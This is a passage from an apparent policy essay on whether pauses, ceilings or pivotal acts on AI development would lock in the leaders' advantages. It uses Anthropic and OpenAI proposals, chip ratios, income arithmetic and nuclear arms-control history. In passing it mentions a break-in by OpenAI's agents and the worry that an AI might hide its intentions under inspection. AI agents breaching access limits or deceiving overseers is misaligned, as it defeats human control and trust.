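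The name "pacing the frontier" and Amodei's other remarks suggest the version that binds only the leaders. Lawfare observed that he repeatedly calls for rules that lighten the burden on smaller, younger companies not working at the frontier. The sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also hold development below the speed of full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally.

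Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI. A speed limit on it would set the leader back most, because the leader has the best AI to do the building. In the example where each system grows by 20 per cent a year, this process widens the leader's margin over the third developer from 40 points to 58. A law that prevented recursive self-improvement could help the challengers even if it slowed them too.

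OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. If nobody may pass a threshold until the whole industry is ready, the proposal is a ceiling that rises from time to time. If each company may pass as soon as it has demonstrated its own safeguards, the best-prepared company goes through alone. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the leader is 10 points ahead of the second developer. The leader meets the requirement and moves on to 120, while the second developer reaches 100 and waits there until it can afford the same safety work. The leader's margin has grown to 20 points, even though the rule treats everyone alike.

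How serious this is depends on whether safety methods spread. Amodei expects companies to adopt one another's published safety innovations, which would make each threshold easier for later companies to meet. A leader that kept its monitoring methods secret would turn a safety rule into a commercial barrier for its competitors.

The choice of measure could also favour some companies over others. OpenAI supports using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to Faisal, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. A company that improved its models mainly through such techniques could go well past the limit without appearing to. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

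### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics call proposals like these regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit its established firms. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring this about. Amodei himself says that Anthropic has had to accept being accused of regulatory capture for advocating regulation.

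Critics in the slowdown dispute charge that the leading AI companies want to stop the race while they are ahead. The evidence is partly circumstantial. Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown in June, soon after overtaking OpenAI in the business market that spring, and OpenAI helped write the July petition. But the proposals also followed a sudden acceleration in AI research and a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which would also worry a sincere person. OpenAI had by then lost the lead it held a year before, so a general halt would have suited it much less than Anthropic.

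The critics can also quote Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the sequel he added that his strategy of drawing other companies towards safer practices works better when Anthropic is ahead. Someone who thinks a company does more good when it is ahead has a principled reason, as well as a financial one, to want it to stay ahead.

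Defenders of a slowdown can answer that a cap on only the best models helps the challengers. Such a cap stops the developer at 100 but lets the one at 60 keep improving, so the challenger can narrow the gap. Critics should therefore check whether a bill also slows companies that are still behind.

This answer is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise about commercial advantage, because a leader that waits while challengers catch up loses its advantage. The two claims are compatible if Amodei meant only that the leading companies would lose nothing to *one another*, since all of them would slow down together. On that reading, the leading companies would keep their ranking while smaller companies gained on all of them. He may also have meant that a company would lose far less under the plan than by pausing alone.

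Even a true ceiling can benefit the leaders in subtler ways. Outside evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost money, and a company with large revenues can pay for them more easily than a startup can. An exemption for small developers postpones this problem until a challenger nears the frontier and begins to threaten the leaders. The leaders would also save money by not racing to build ever larger models, and an agreement among competitors to limit such a race can look much like a cartel.

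Once several companies reach the cap, they have to compete on something other than model quality. A company with more money, data centres and existing customers may still beat others whose models are equally good. Axios mentioned the "cash moat" with which Google's parent company, Alphabet, had won over investors. Customers would probably gain from lower prices, but the developer at 60 could reach 100 and find that a model at that level no longer earned much.

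The leaders have made some sacrifices that their rivals don't have to match. Faisal reported that, on the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks. At 20 points a year, six weeks is a little over 2 points, or nearly a quarter of a 10-point lead. A company that cared only about staying ahead would not have done this unless it expected the delay to help bring about rules that protected the rest of its lead.

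Capture is therefore a serious risk in the details of the rules, but a weak objection to a ceiling itself. It is a much stronger objection to a general halt, which would protect the leading companies whatever their motives, at least if challengers had been gaining on them.

### Catching up by copying

A ceiling lets those behind catch up only if they have a way to do it. Many do it partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies, even without a treaty, would have the advantage of slowing China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

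This is compatible with a narrowing gap. A copier that always stays six months behind the leader would trail by 10 points while the leader gains 20 points a year. If the leader slowed to 10 points a year, the copier would slow to the same rate but trail by only 5 points. If the leader stopped, the copier would reach the same level, or close to it, six months later. Pacing therefore slows the copier but also brings it closer to the leader, so the AI Futures Project can be right about speed without having shown that China would stay behind.

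Open-weight models are the clearest case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The best of them still trail the best closed models, but a ceiling would give them time to catch up. If they did, a government, university or small company could have a model as good as the leader's without depending on the leader, which would spread capability more widely than any other outcome of a freeze.

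Publishing the weights of a model at the cap might defeat the cap's purpose. A cap exists because more capable systems are thought to be dangerous, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or reliably prevent people from training the model further. If the cap were 100, governments might therefore let closed models reach it but forbid anyone to publish the weights of models above 80. Developers whose whole appeal is openness would then face a lower cap than everyone else.

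Anthropic's position is in between. Willison reported in August that the company denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, while Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He gave security reasons, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the danger that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States. Whatever the merits of those reasons, a crackdown would remove one of the cheapest ways of catching up. A freeze that caps only the leaders lets others catch up to them if copying is free, and each restriction on copying makes the freeze a little more like a general halt.

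### A ceiling for Americans and a handicap for China

The difference between a ceiling and a one-sided freeze is clearest between countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a separate paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028, Anthropic called computing power a substantial advantage of the democracies and urged them "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up".

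Suppose an American leader is at 100 points and a Chinese developer is at 90. If the American slows to 10 points a year and the Chinese developer continues at 20, they draw level after a year. If a chip shortage also holds the Chinese developer to 10, it stays 10 points behind for as long as the policy lasts. American challengers would then face a rising ceiling, while Chinese ones would face something much closer to a general halt. This would keep the Chinese side from catching up, though it would not be a one-sided freeze, because no one would have taken a working system from China.

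An American who wants to press ahead can object that pacing under this plan gives up part of the US lead. A Chinese official can reply that the plan protects that lead, since it asks China to accept limits while keeping the chip restrictions that put it at a disadvantage. Both objections have some force, because pacing alone would shrink the lead and the export controls are meant to prevent that. How much of the lead would survive depends on how well the controls work and whether China would sign an agreement that included them.

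Countries outside the rivalry have a different grievance. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, argued that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposed a United Nations process on verification and said the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be central in setting testing standards. Under its proposal, a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Such a body would not by itself make those states more capable, but it would give them some influence over where the cap is set and who may exceed it. Amodei's second step leaves those decisions to companies and governments in the democracies.

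The White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, suggests that the two powers can cooperate on smaller things. But neither side gives up any capability by setting up a hotline, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether either would accept a cap.

### When nobody has agreed to the freeze

A slowdown that everyone negotiates involves very different bargaining from a pivotal act that one party imposes, but who gains depends on the same things in both cases: who may keep advancing, where the limit lies, and whether those behind still have chips and know-how.

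Under an agreement, a developer that expects to overtake the leader will not sign a general halt unless somebody compensates it. It might sign a ceiling, particularly if it fears what the race will lead to. Because its consent also matters, the leader may ask for a higher ceiling or for protection against copying. The weaker party's power to refuse pushes the terms towards letting it catch up. China has this power in any global agreement, but the smallest companies often lack it because their governments can bind them without their consent.

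The executor of a pivotal act does not need its rivals' agreement. It might set a ceiling for itself out of fairness, or to make governments less hostile, but nothing forces it to. Rivals also could not insist on embedded evaluators, so even an honest executor would struggle to prove that it was keeping to its ceiling.

Even a generous executor has to set the cap below its own level if it must enforce the freeze itself. If its level is 100 and it sets the cap at 100, its rivals will eventually have systems that could melt its chips or break the freeze in some other way. The AI companies of 2026 can discuss a common cap at the leader's level because none of them proposes to hold the others down by force.

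Suppose the executor caps its rivals at 80. The second developer has to come down from 90, the third may climb from 60, and the scores settle at 100, 80 and 80. Premise 2 is then true between the executor and its rivals, which can never reach 100, but false among the rivals, because the third developer has caught up with the second. The third developer has 20 points more than a general halt would have left it, so it might reasonably prefer this freeze to a halt that also bound the executor.

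## Whether a freeze preserves existing inequalities, and for how long

The scores of 100, 80 and 80 measure only AI capability. Wages, populations, armies and governments could still change during a freeze that held those scores constant for decades. So even if premise 3 is true, and stopping AI closes one route by which weaker parties could have improved their position, they may have others. Premise 4, that the stop lasts long enough to matter, depends partly on how quickly those other routes work.

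### Three meanings of "locked in"

The claim that a freeze locks in inequality could mean that ranks stay the same, so that the richest country at the start of the freeze is still the richest at the end. It could also mean that relative gaps stay the same, so that a country with ten times its neighbour's income still has ten times as much at the end. Or it could mean that nobody can change the arrangement any more, whatever the ranks and gaps are.

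Writers on AI risk mostly use "lock-in" to mean an irreversible arrangement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, gives a stable, global authoritarian regime as its example. People who complain that a slowdown protects the leading companies usually mean that it preserves the companies' ranking or the gaps between them.

If a poor country grows quickly from a very low start, its income gap with richer countries can shrink for a long time before its rank changes. An executor that nobody could overrule might also let poor countries overtake rich ones, so the distribution of income could change even while control over AI stayed locked in.

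### Incomes without new AI

Suppose one country has a tenth of another's income per head. Income per head grows at 4 per cent a year in the poorer country and 1 per cent in the richer one, with no new AI in either. The ratio of the richer country's income per head to the poorer's falls by a factor of 1.04/1.01 each year, so the poorer country catches up after ln 10 / ln(1.04/1.01) years, or about 79.

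| Year | Richer country | Poorer country | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 90 |
| 20 | 122 | 22 | 5.6 | 100 |
| 32 | 137 | 35 | 3.9 | 102 |
| 50 | 164 | 71 | 2.3 | 93 |
| 79 | 219 | 222 | 1.0 | −2 |

The countries' ranks stay the same for almost the whole period, but the ratio between them falls from the first year. The difference in money widens for about three decades because 1 per cent of 100 is more than 4 per cent of 10. In year 32 the difference is larger than ever, but the ratio has fallen by more than half, so a critic and a defender of the freeze could each cite a true figure.

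Few countries keep up the growth assumed for the poorer country in this example for a lifetime. At 2 per cent a year, it would need about 234 years to catch up. But states buy weapons and chips out of their total output, not out of income per head. If the poorer country has five times as many people, its economy starts at half the size of the richer one's and, at the example's original growth rate, overtakes it after about 24 years. The country able to afford the largest army could therefore change during a thirty-year freeze.

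After a minimal pivotal act, a parliament could still tax fortunes, and voters could replace the parliament. Within a country, such decisions might easily affect inequality more than a decade of AI progress would, whether that progress increased inequality or reduced it.

None of this refutes premise 3, which compares the freeze with what AI would otherwise have done. The freeze delays the poorer country's progress by decades if AI would have raised its growth from 4 per cent to 8, but helps it if AI would have enriched mainly the richer country. The example does show, however, that income gaps can narrow substantially during a freeze on AI.

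A slowdown that lets capability keep rising could change incomes much faster than this. In AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The American government pays a "Citizen's Dividend" to deal with unemployment. With such fast growth, people's incomes would depend largely on who owned the machines and what governments did with the proceeds, so the income distribution of 2026 would be unlikely to last.

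### What stops when models stop improving

A freeze most clearly preserves the advantages of having a better model. If only one company's system can design a certain kind of drug, and nobody may train another, the company can keep that business for as long as the freeze lasts. Competitors cannot win it by building a better system, though the company may lose it earlier if its patents expire or its staff leave with the know-how.

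A freeze on development doesn't stop existing AI from spreading. Hospitals, factories and armies could spend years learning to use the models they already have. A 2026 report by the bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable AI will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting on wide adoption, cheap open models and exports to developing countries. A general halt would end the race to build more capable models, but competition over adoption and exports would continue. On this description, a halt might favour China even though it is behind in models, but the report doesn't show that either strategy works.

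But putting AI to wide use takes chips, and the United States has far more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12, a ratio of a little over six to one. It argued that China's models could catch up while China still lacked the capacity to deploy AI broadly at home or sell it abroad. Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at about nine to one and the American lead in research at only a few months. The two estimates may not cover the same chips, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

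Parrack concludes that the United States can afford to slow its research, because nine times the chips would still run something like nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its computing power into research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for everything else. (With nine units against one, each side spends half a unit and keeps 8.5 and 0.5.)

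So a freeze on capability can remove a lead of a few months in AI development and leave a much larger lead in chips untouched. This supports the claim that a freeze favors incumbents, at least if it spares chips, and undermines the fear that slowing down means handing the lead to China. But the chip advantage can change during a freeze. China could spend twenty years building chip factories, and a minimal act would not forbid this unless the executor counted the factories as preparation for dangerous AI. If the executor melts every GPU, the nine-to-one American advantage disappears immediately.

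### The date on which the freeze begins

A freeze can prolong a lead that would otherwise have been temporary. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its rival gains half a month on it every month, so the rival would catch up in a year. If a ten-year halt starts today, the lead stays at six months during the halt, and the rival then needs another year to close it. The rival spends eleven years in second place instead of one. If the same halt starts ten months from now, it preserves a lead of only one month. If it starts in fourteen months, the rival will already be ahead, and the halt will preserve the rival's lead.

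A small change in the date of a freeze can alter who holds the advantage for a decade. Every possible date favors someone, but any agreement has to set one, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its cut-off for counting as a nuclear power.

The best time for a freeze, from China's point of view, depends on whether the American lead is shrinking or growing. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts believed both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance because they were anxious that China was closing the gap. The newspaper is not neutral, but if the gap is closing, an early general halt would hurt China more than a late one. AI 2040 assumes instead that the gap will widen. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes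 its prediction that by 2029 the United States will have a significant lead in AI and an advantage in computing power that makes the lead grow. In that case, China should want a freeze soon, before the gap widens further.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 urged the democracies to protect their lead in computing power. In Anthropic's view, whether that lead grows or shrinks depends on policy. A government that believed this would see export controls as more urgent than a freeze. If it feared that the controls would fail, it would have a selfish reason to prefer a freeze while the lead lasted.

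Safety arguments also affect when a freeze should happen. *AI pause*, a post in favour of pausing as soon as possible, questions the common view that developers should wait until the last moment so that they have the most advanced AI to help with safety research during the pause. If the leader's AI speeds up its own research, waiting would also give the leader more time to extend its lead before the freeze. A pivotal act requires a system that others cannot resist, so it would tend to happen near the time when the executor's lead was largest.

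### Preserved positions as a merit

Some writers see preserving competitive positions as an advantage of a slowdown. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) uses game theory to argue that AI developers are caught in a race that leaves them all worse off. If everyone slowed down together, Dasdan argues, risks would fall, governments would have time to act, AI's benefits would still arrive, and relative competitive positions would stay the same.

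Preserving the current ranking of developers makes a freeze easier to agree on. A leader is more likely to hold back if it can keep its place, and a company in the middle may be glad that nobody below will pass it. Dasdan adds that no developer knows in advance who would win the race, so even the current leader may expect to do worse by racing than by holding back.

However, Dasdan also argues that technological leads may be temporary, because others can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has. If so, a freeze that keeps everyone in place benefits developers who would have fallen behind at the expense of those who would have moved up. The argument for mutual restraint requires *every* party to prefer restraint to the race. Preserving positions makes restraint more attractive to the leader but less attractive to a challenger, which must fear the race's dangers enough to give up its chance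 of winning. Dasdan does not estimate how probable those dangers are, and says that developers may discount them.

### Whether a temporary freeze would end

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's agenda) gave the fullest argument that a freeze might outlast its purpose. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that had no fixed expiry and delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation.

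Barnett divides past moratoriums on technology into those that were soon lifted and those that became law. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 but soon resumed it, and the 2014 moratorium on making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then planned to close all its nuclear plants. Regulation can also stall a technology without a ban. Nuclear plants are legal to build in the United States, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which Barnett blames partly on steadily tighter rules.

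Barnett had several reasons to expect that AI would follow the German pattern:

- Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI is safe, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions under close inspection. If developers must supply a proof, they may fail for decades.
- Computing power would pile up during the pause. On the day it ended, developers could use all of it at once, and capability might jump almost overnight. The longer the pause, the larger the jump, and the more frightening it would be to end it.
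- People who had never cared about the original danger would defend the ban, for example to protect their jobs.

Barnett also thought that a long pause would be extremely hard to maintain. Any country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and governments have not even managed to eliminate tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, whose effects on institutions and culture might persist after the pause ended. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that the bodies needed to enforce a worldwide pause would unacceptably raise the risk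 of permanent global tyranny.

One commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The commenter doubted that Western countries would agree to constant surveillance, and thought a pause could bring most of its benefit without being indefinite. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so such government is not a remote possibility. Another commenter said a pause need not be all or nothing. Research could continue, and regulators could allow particular kinds of AI as experts learned to make them safe, so the restrictions would shrink gradually without any one vote on whether to end them. Barnett objected to a moratorium in the ordinary sense, under which nobody may build the technology at all, but not to permanent rules against dangerous AI.

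Some advocates want a long pause. Rob Bensinger supported one in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* because he considered humanity "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than people.

AI 2040 warns that a freeze might be too short. It argues that treaties don't last forever, and that even a well-run full stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Its example is the START agreements on nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia, which fell apart after thirty years. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, reported that President Trump wanted a better and longer-lasting treaty, but the old limits had lapsed before anyone agreed on new ones.

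Barnett's historical cases can't settle whether the more realistic fear is that an AI ban will break or that it will drag on. Scientists resumed recombinant DNA research after agreeing on laboratory safety rules, while few powerful people stood to gain from human cloning. AI has no agreed safety test, which makes a ban likely to drag on, but it also has rich and impatient developers, which makes a ban likely to break.

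Those who expect a freeze to collapse assume that states will defect, withdraw or refuse to accept surveillance. The executor of a pivotal act wouldn't need their cooperation if it could melt any new cluster, so the strongest reply to Barnett, that governments would sooner give up the pause, is much weaker in this case. His reasons for expecting an extension still apply, because the executor would also lack a proof of safety and fear the jump in capability. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to hold for a freeze that one party imposes than for one that many parties agree to. An imposed freeze is also more likely to produce an arrangement that nobody else can change.

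### What it would take to lift a halt

Barnett and Scher propose an internationally coordinated halt that lasts as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Humanity could lift the halt once it had "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades of focused work, and they say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. The standard resembles the one that Matthew Barnett thought might never be met, but it requires confidence rather than strict proof.

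They expect that people could keep using narrow AI in biology and medicine during the halt, and that more uses would be permitted as understanding improved. Matthew Barnett's critics had a similar gradual relaxation in mind. The halt would also have to survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar condition, holding superintelligence back until people can develop it safely.

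AI 2040 sets a shorter period. Its co-author Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the example above, a decade would only reduce the income ratio from 10 to about 7.5.

The phrase "justified confidence" leaves open whose confidence counts. A country catching up through ordinary growth gains from each further year of the halt, so it has reason to find the evidence insufficient, while a country with a large but shrinking advantage in chips has reason to be satisfied early. Both could argue honestly about safety and still reach the conclusions that suit them. Barnett and Scher recognize that a long halt concentrates power, and they warn that central control of computing brings a major risk of authoritarianism. They rate the danger of a bad lock-in as medium under a halt and high under an American national project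 to dominate AI.

### The head start when a freeze ends

Developers' relative positions may change during a freeze. If the executor keeps doing research for twenty years and the others actually stop, it gains twenty years of research on them. Safety research alone could be nearly as valuable. If developers must show that their AI is safe before they resume, a party that already knows how to do this can resume first, while the others wait until they work out how or it tells them.

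An agreement can create the same problem. Barnett and Scher consider letting one secure, closely monitored project continue during the halt, perhaps as an international scientific collaboration like the physics laboratory CERN. They ask what controls would make it democratic, how countries would share its benefits, and what anybody could do if a party in sole control of AI development broke its promises. States whose scientists worked on the project would gain experience that other states lacked, even if the project published every result.

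Secret research is harder to deal with. AI 2040 accepts that no pause can stop every covert project, and that the risk of one succeeding grows with time. The longer everyone else complies, the further ahead a successful covert project would be.

A party with more computing power has an advantage when a freeze ends, even if it obeyed the rules. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both resumed on the same day with equally good models, the American laboratory would do 1.9 years of work at the Chinese pace in the first year, and its rival would need almost eleven more months to reach the same point. Even if a freeze let the weaker side draw level, the gap would start to reopen as soon as development resumed.

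AI 2040's plan tries to deal with head starts in both research and hardware. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, so nobody can build a private research lead. To deal with a hardware lead, the scenario has China put its new data centres in Canada and the United States put its new ones in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's forces. If the deal breaks down, the owners are supposed to destroy their chips before the rival can seize them. Larsen concedes that building so many data centres makes sense only if this destruction is reliable. Otherwise the new race would begin with far more computing power than the old one had.

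An executor doesn't have to accept any such terms. It can start the freeze once its own chips are in place, and it can tell its own laboratories months before anyone else. It could instead give everyone a year's notice and publish its research, which would remove much of the advantage. But rivals couldn't check that it had published everything, and by the time they discovered that it hadn't, it might have a lead they could not close.

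## What nuclear arms control shows about freezing a balance of power

Governments have tried at least twice to freeze the spread of nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but it failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which is still in force, let five states keep the bomb and asked all others to do without it. Neither was a pivotal act, because both needed the consent of other states. But both times, the states that proposed the freeze already had the bomb, and others suspected them of trying to make their lead permanent.

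### The order of steps in 1946

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities dangerous to world security and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear knowledge so that it could recognise cheating. The executor of a pivotal act has much the same reason to keep an AI superior to everyone else's.

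In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and begin disposing of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control, with punishments for violators, was working. He set no date, and he made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes", so politicians in Washington could still have blocked it.

The Baruch Plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked out partway through and lost little. Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, from vetoing punishments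 for atomic violations.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Compliance checks would come afterwards, the veto would remain, and each state would punish violators under its own laws.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | The Soviet Union reveals its resources, and the United States keeps its bombs | The United States destroys its bombs, and nobody yet inspects the Soviet Union |
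| Last steps | The United States disposes of its bombs | States set up controls |
| If the process collapses halfway | The United States has bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | Neither side has bombs, but the Soviet Union may have a secret project |

On paper, both plans ended with no state having the bomb. They differed in the order of steps, and so in who would bear the risk in the meantime. Each side saw the other's order as a one-sided freeze. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's proposal as a device for maintaining the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Americans were rapidly demobilising their conventional forces, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls while they believed Soviet troops threatened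 Europe.

Smaller, overlapping steps might have reduced the risk to both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an earlier State Department plan that allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But some concessions are much easier to reverse than others. If talks collapsed, the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, but American officers would still know where the Soviet Union's uranium was. An AI agreement that began with inspections of data centres would create a similar problem for any country that feared an attack on its data centres.

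Fairer terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, and that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. In the commission's final vote that December, ten members supported the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so it went no further.

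The Soviet Union improved its relative position by refusing the Baruch Plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending a US monopoly that the plan would have left in place for an unspecified time. In this case, the weaker party did catch up by racing, as premise 3 claims. But the race also made the world far more dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

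Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for guidance on AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals cannot be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes reviving the idea of a powerful international organisation, but giving all signatories a say in how fast the frontier advances. This would address Molotov's complaint better than Baruch's order did, though a rival that expected to catch up soon might still refuse.

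### A right that depends on a date

By the 1960s the Soviet Union was an incumbent too. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the two superpowers, expecting a wave of new nuclear states, tacitly worked together to prevent it. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT let states that had caught up keep their weapons and called for those further behind to stop, whereas the Baruch Plan had called for a rival to stop before it caught up.

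The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grants rights according to when a state first had the bomb, a practice known as grandfathering. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, just over two years before the cut-off.

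A state's conduct made no difference to its status. France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992 but still counted as nuclear-weapon states when they joined. A state that tested its first bomb in 1968 could never qualify, however responsibly it behaved. No state could rush to qualify, because the cut-off had passed before the treaty opened for signature. The definition is very hard to change, since all five nuclear-weapon states must approve any amendment.

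India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty placed the heaviest obligations on states without the bomb while leaving the others free to build more. India had also lost a border war to China in 1962, and the treaty would have permanently denied it a weapon that China could keep. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, although the treaty would have let it keep its nuclear weapons. India never signed, and an Indian foreign minister later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

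### What the other states were promised

The states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received two main promises. Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

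The obligations differ in how easily anyone can enforce them. A state without the bomb gives up the right to build one as soon as it joins, and it must accept IAEA inspections. A nuclear-weapon state only has to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline and no inspector to report a failure. The Baruch Plan had a similar sequence, in which the weaker side had to act first and the stronger side promised to follow.

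The promise of peaceful technology was partly kept. Many states obtained research reactors and some obtained nuclear power, but the benefit was smaller than hoped for in the 1950s. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). Supplying countries also tightened their export rules after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. In 2008 they exempted India from the main restriction, which gave a state that had refused the treaty's terms much of the peaceful technology promised to those that accepted them.

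Nuclear arsenals have shrunk substantially, though the treaty deserves only part of the credit. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) puts the number of weapons produced during the arms race at well over 50,000. About 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. That decline now seems to be ending. SIPRI expects new deployments to outpace dismantlement in the coming years, and one of its researchers says the nuclear-weapon states are sidelining their disarmament commitments.

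States without the bomb also gave up their best chance to insist on disarmament. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In return, the states without the bomb got a stronger review process, a commitment to conclude a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Since the extension, the states without the bomb can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, only to leave it, which is much riskier for any one of them.

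In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It was partly a protest against the failure to carry out Article VI, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. In May 2026, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

### Who kept the advantage

The five states still have their legal privilege, but they no longer have a monopoly on nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has around 60 warheads.

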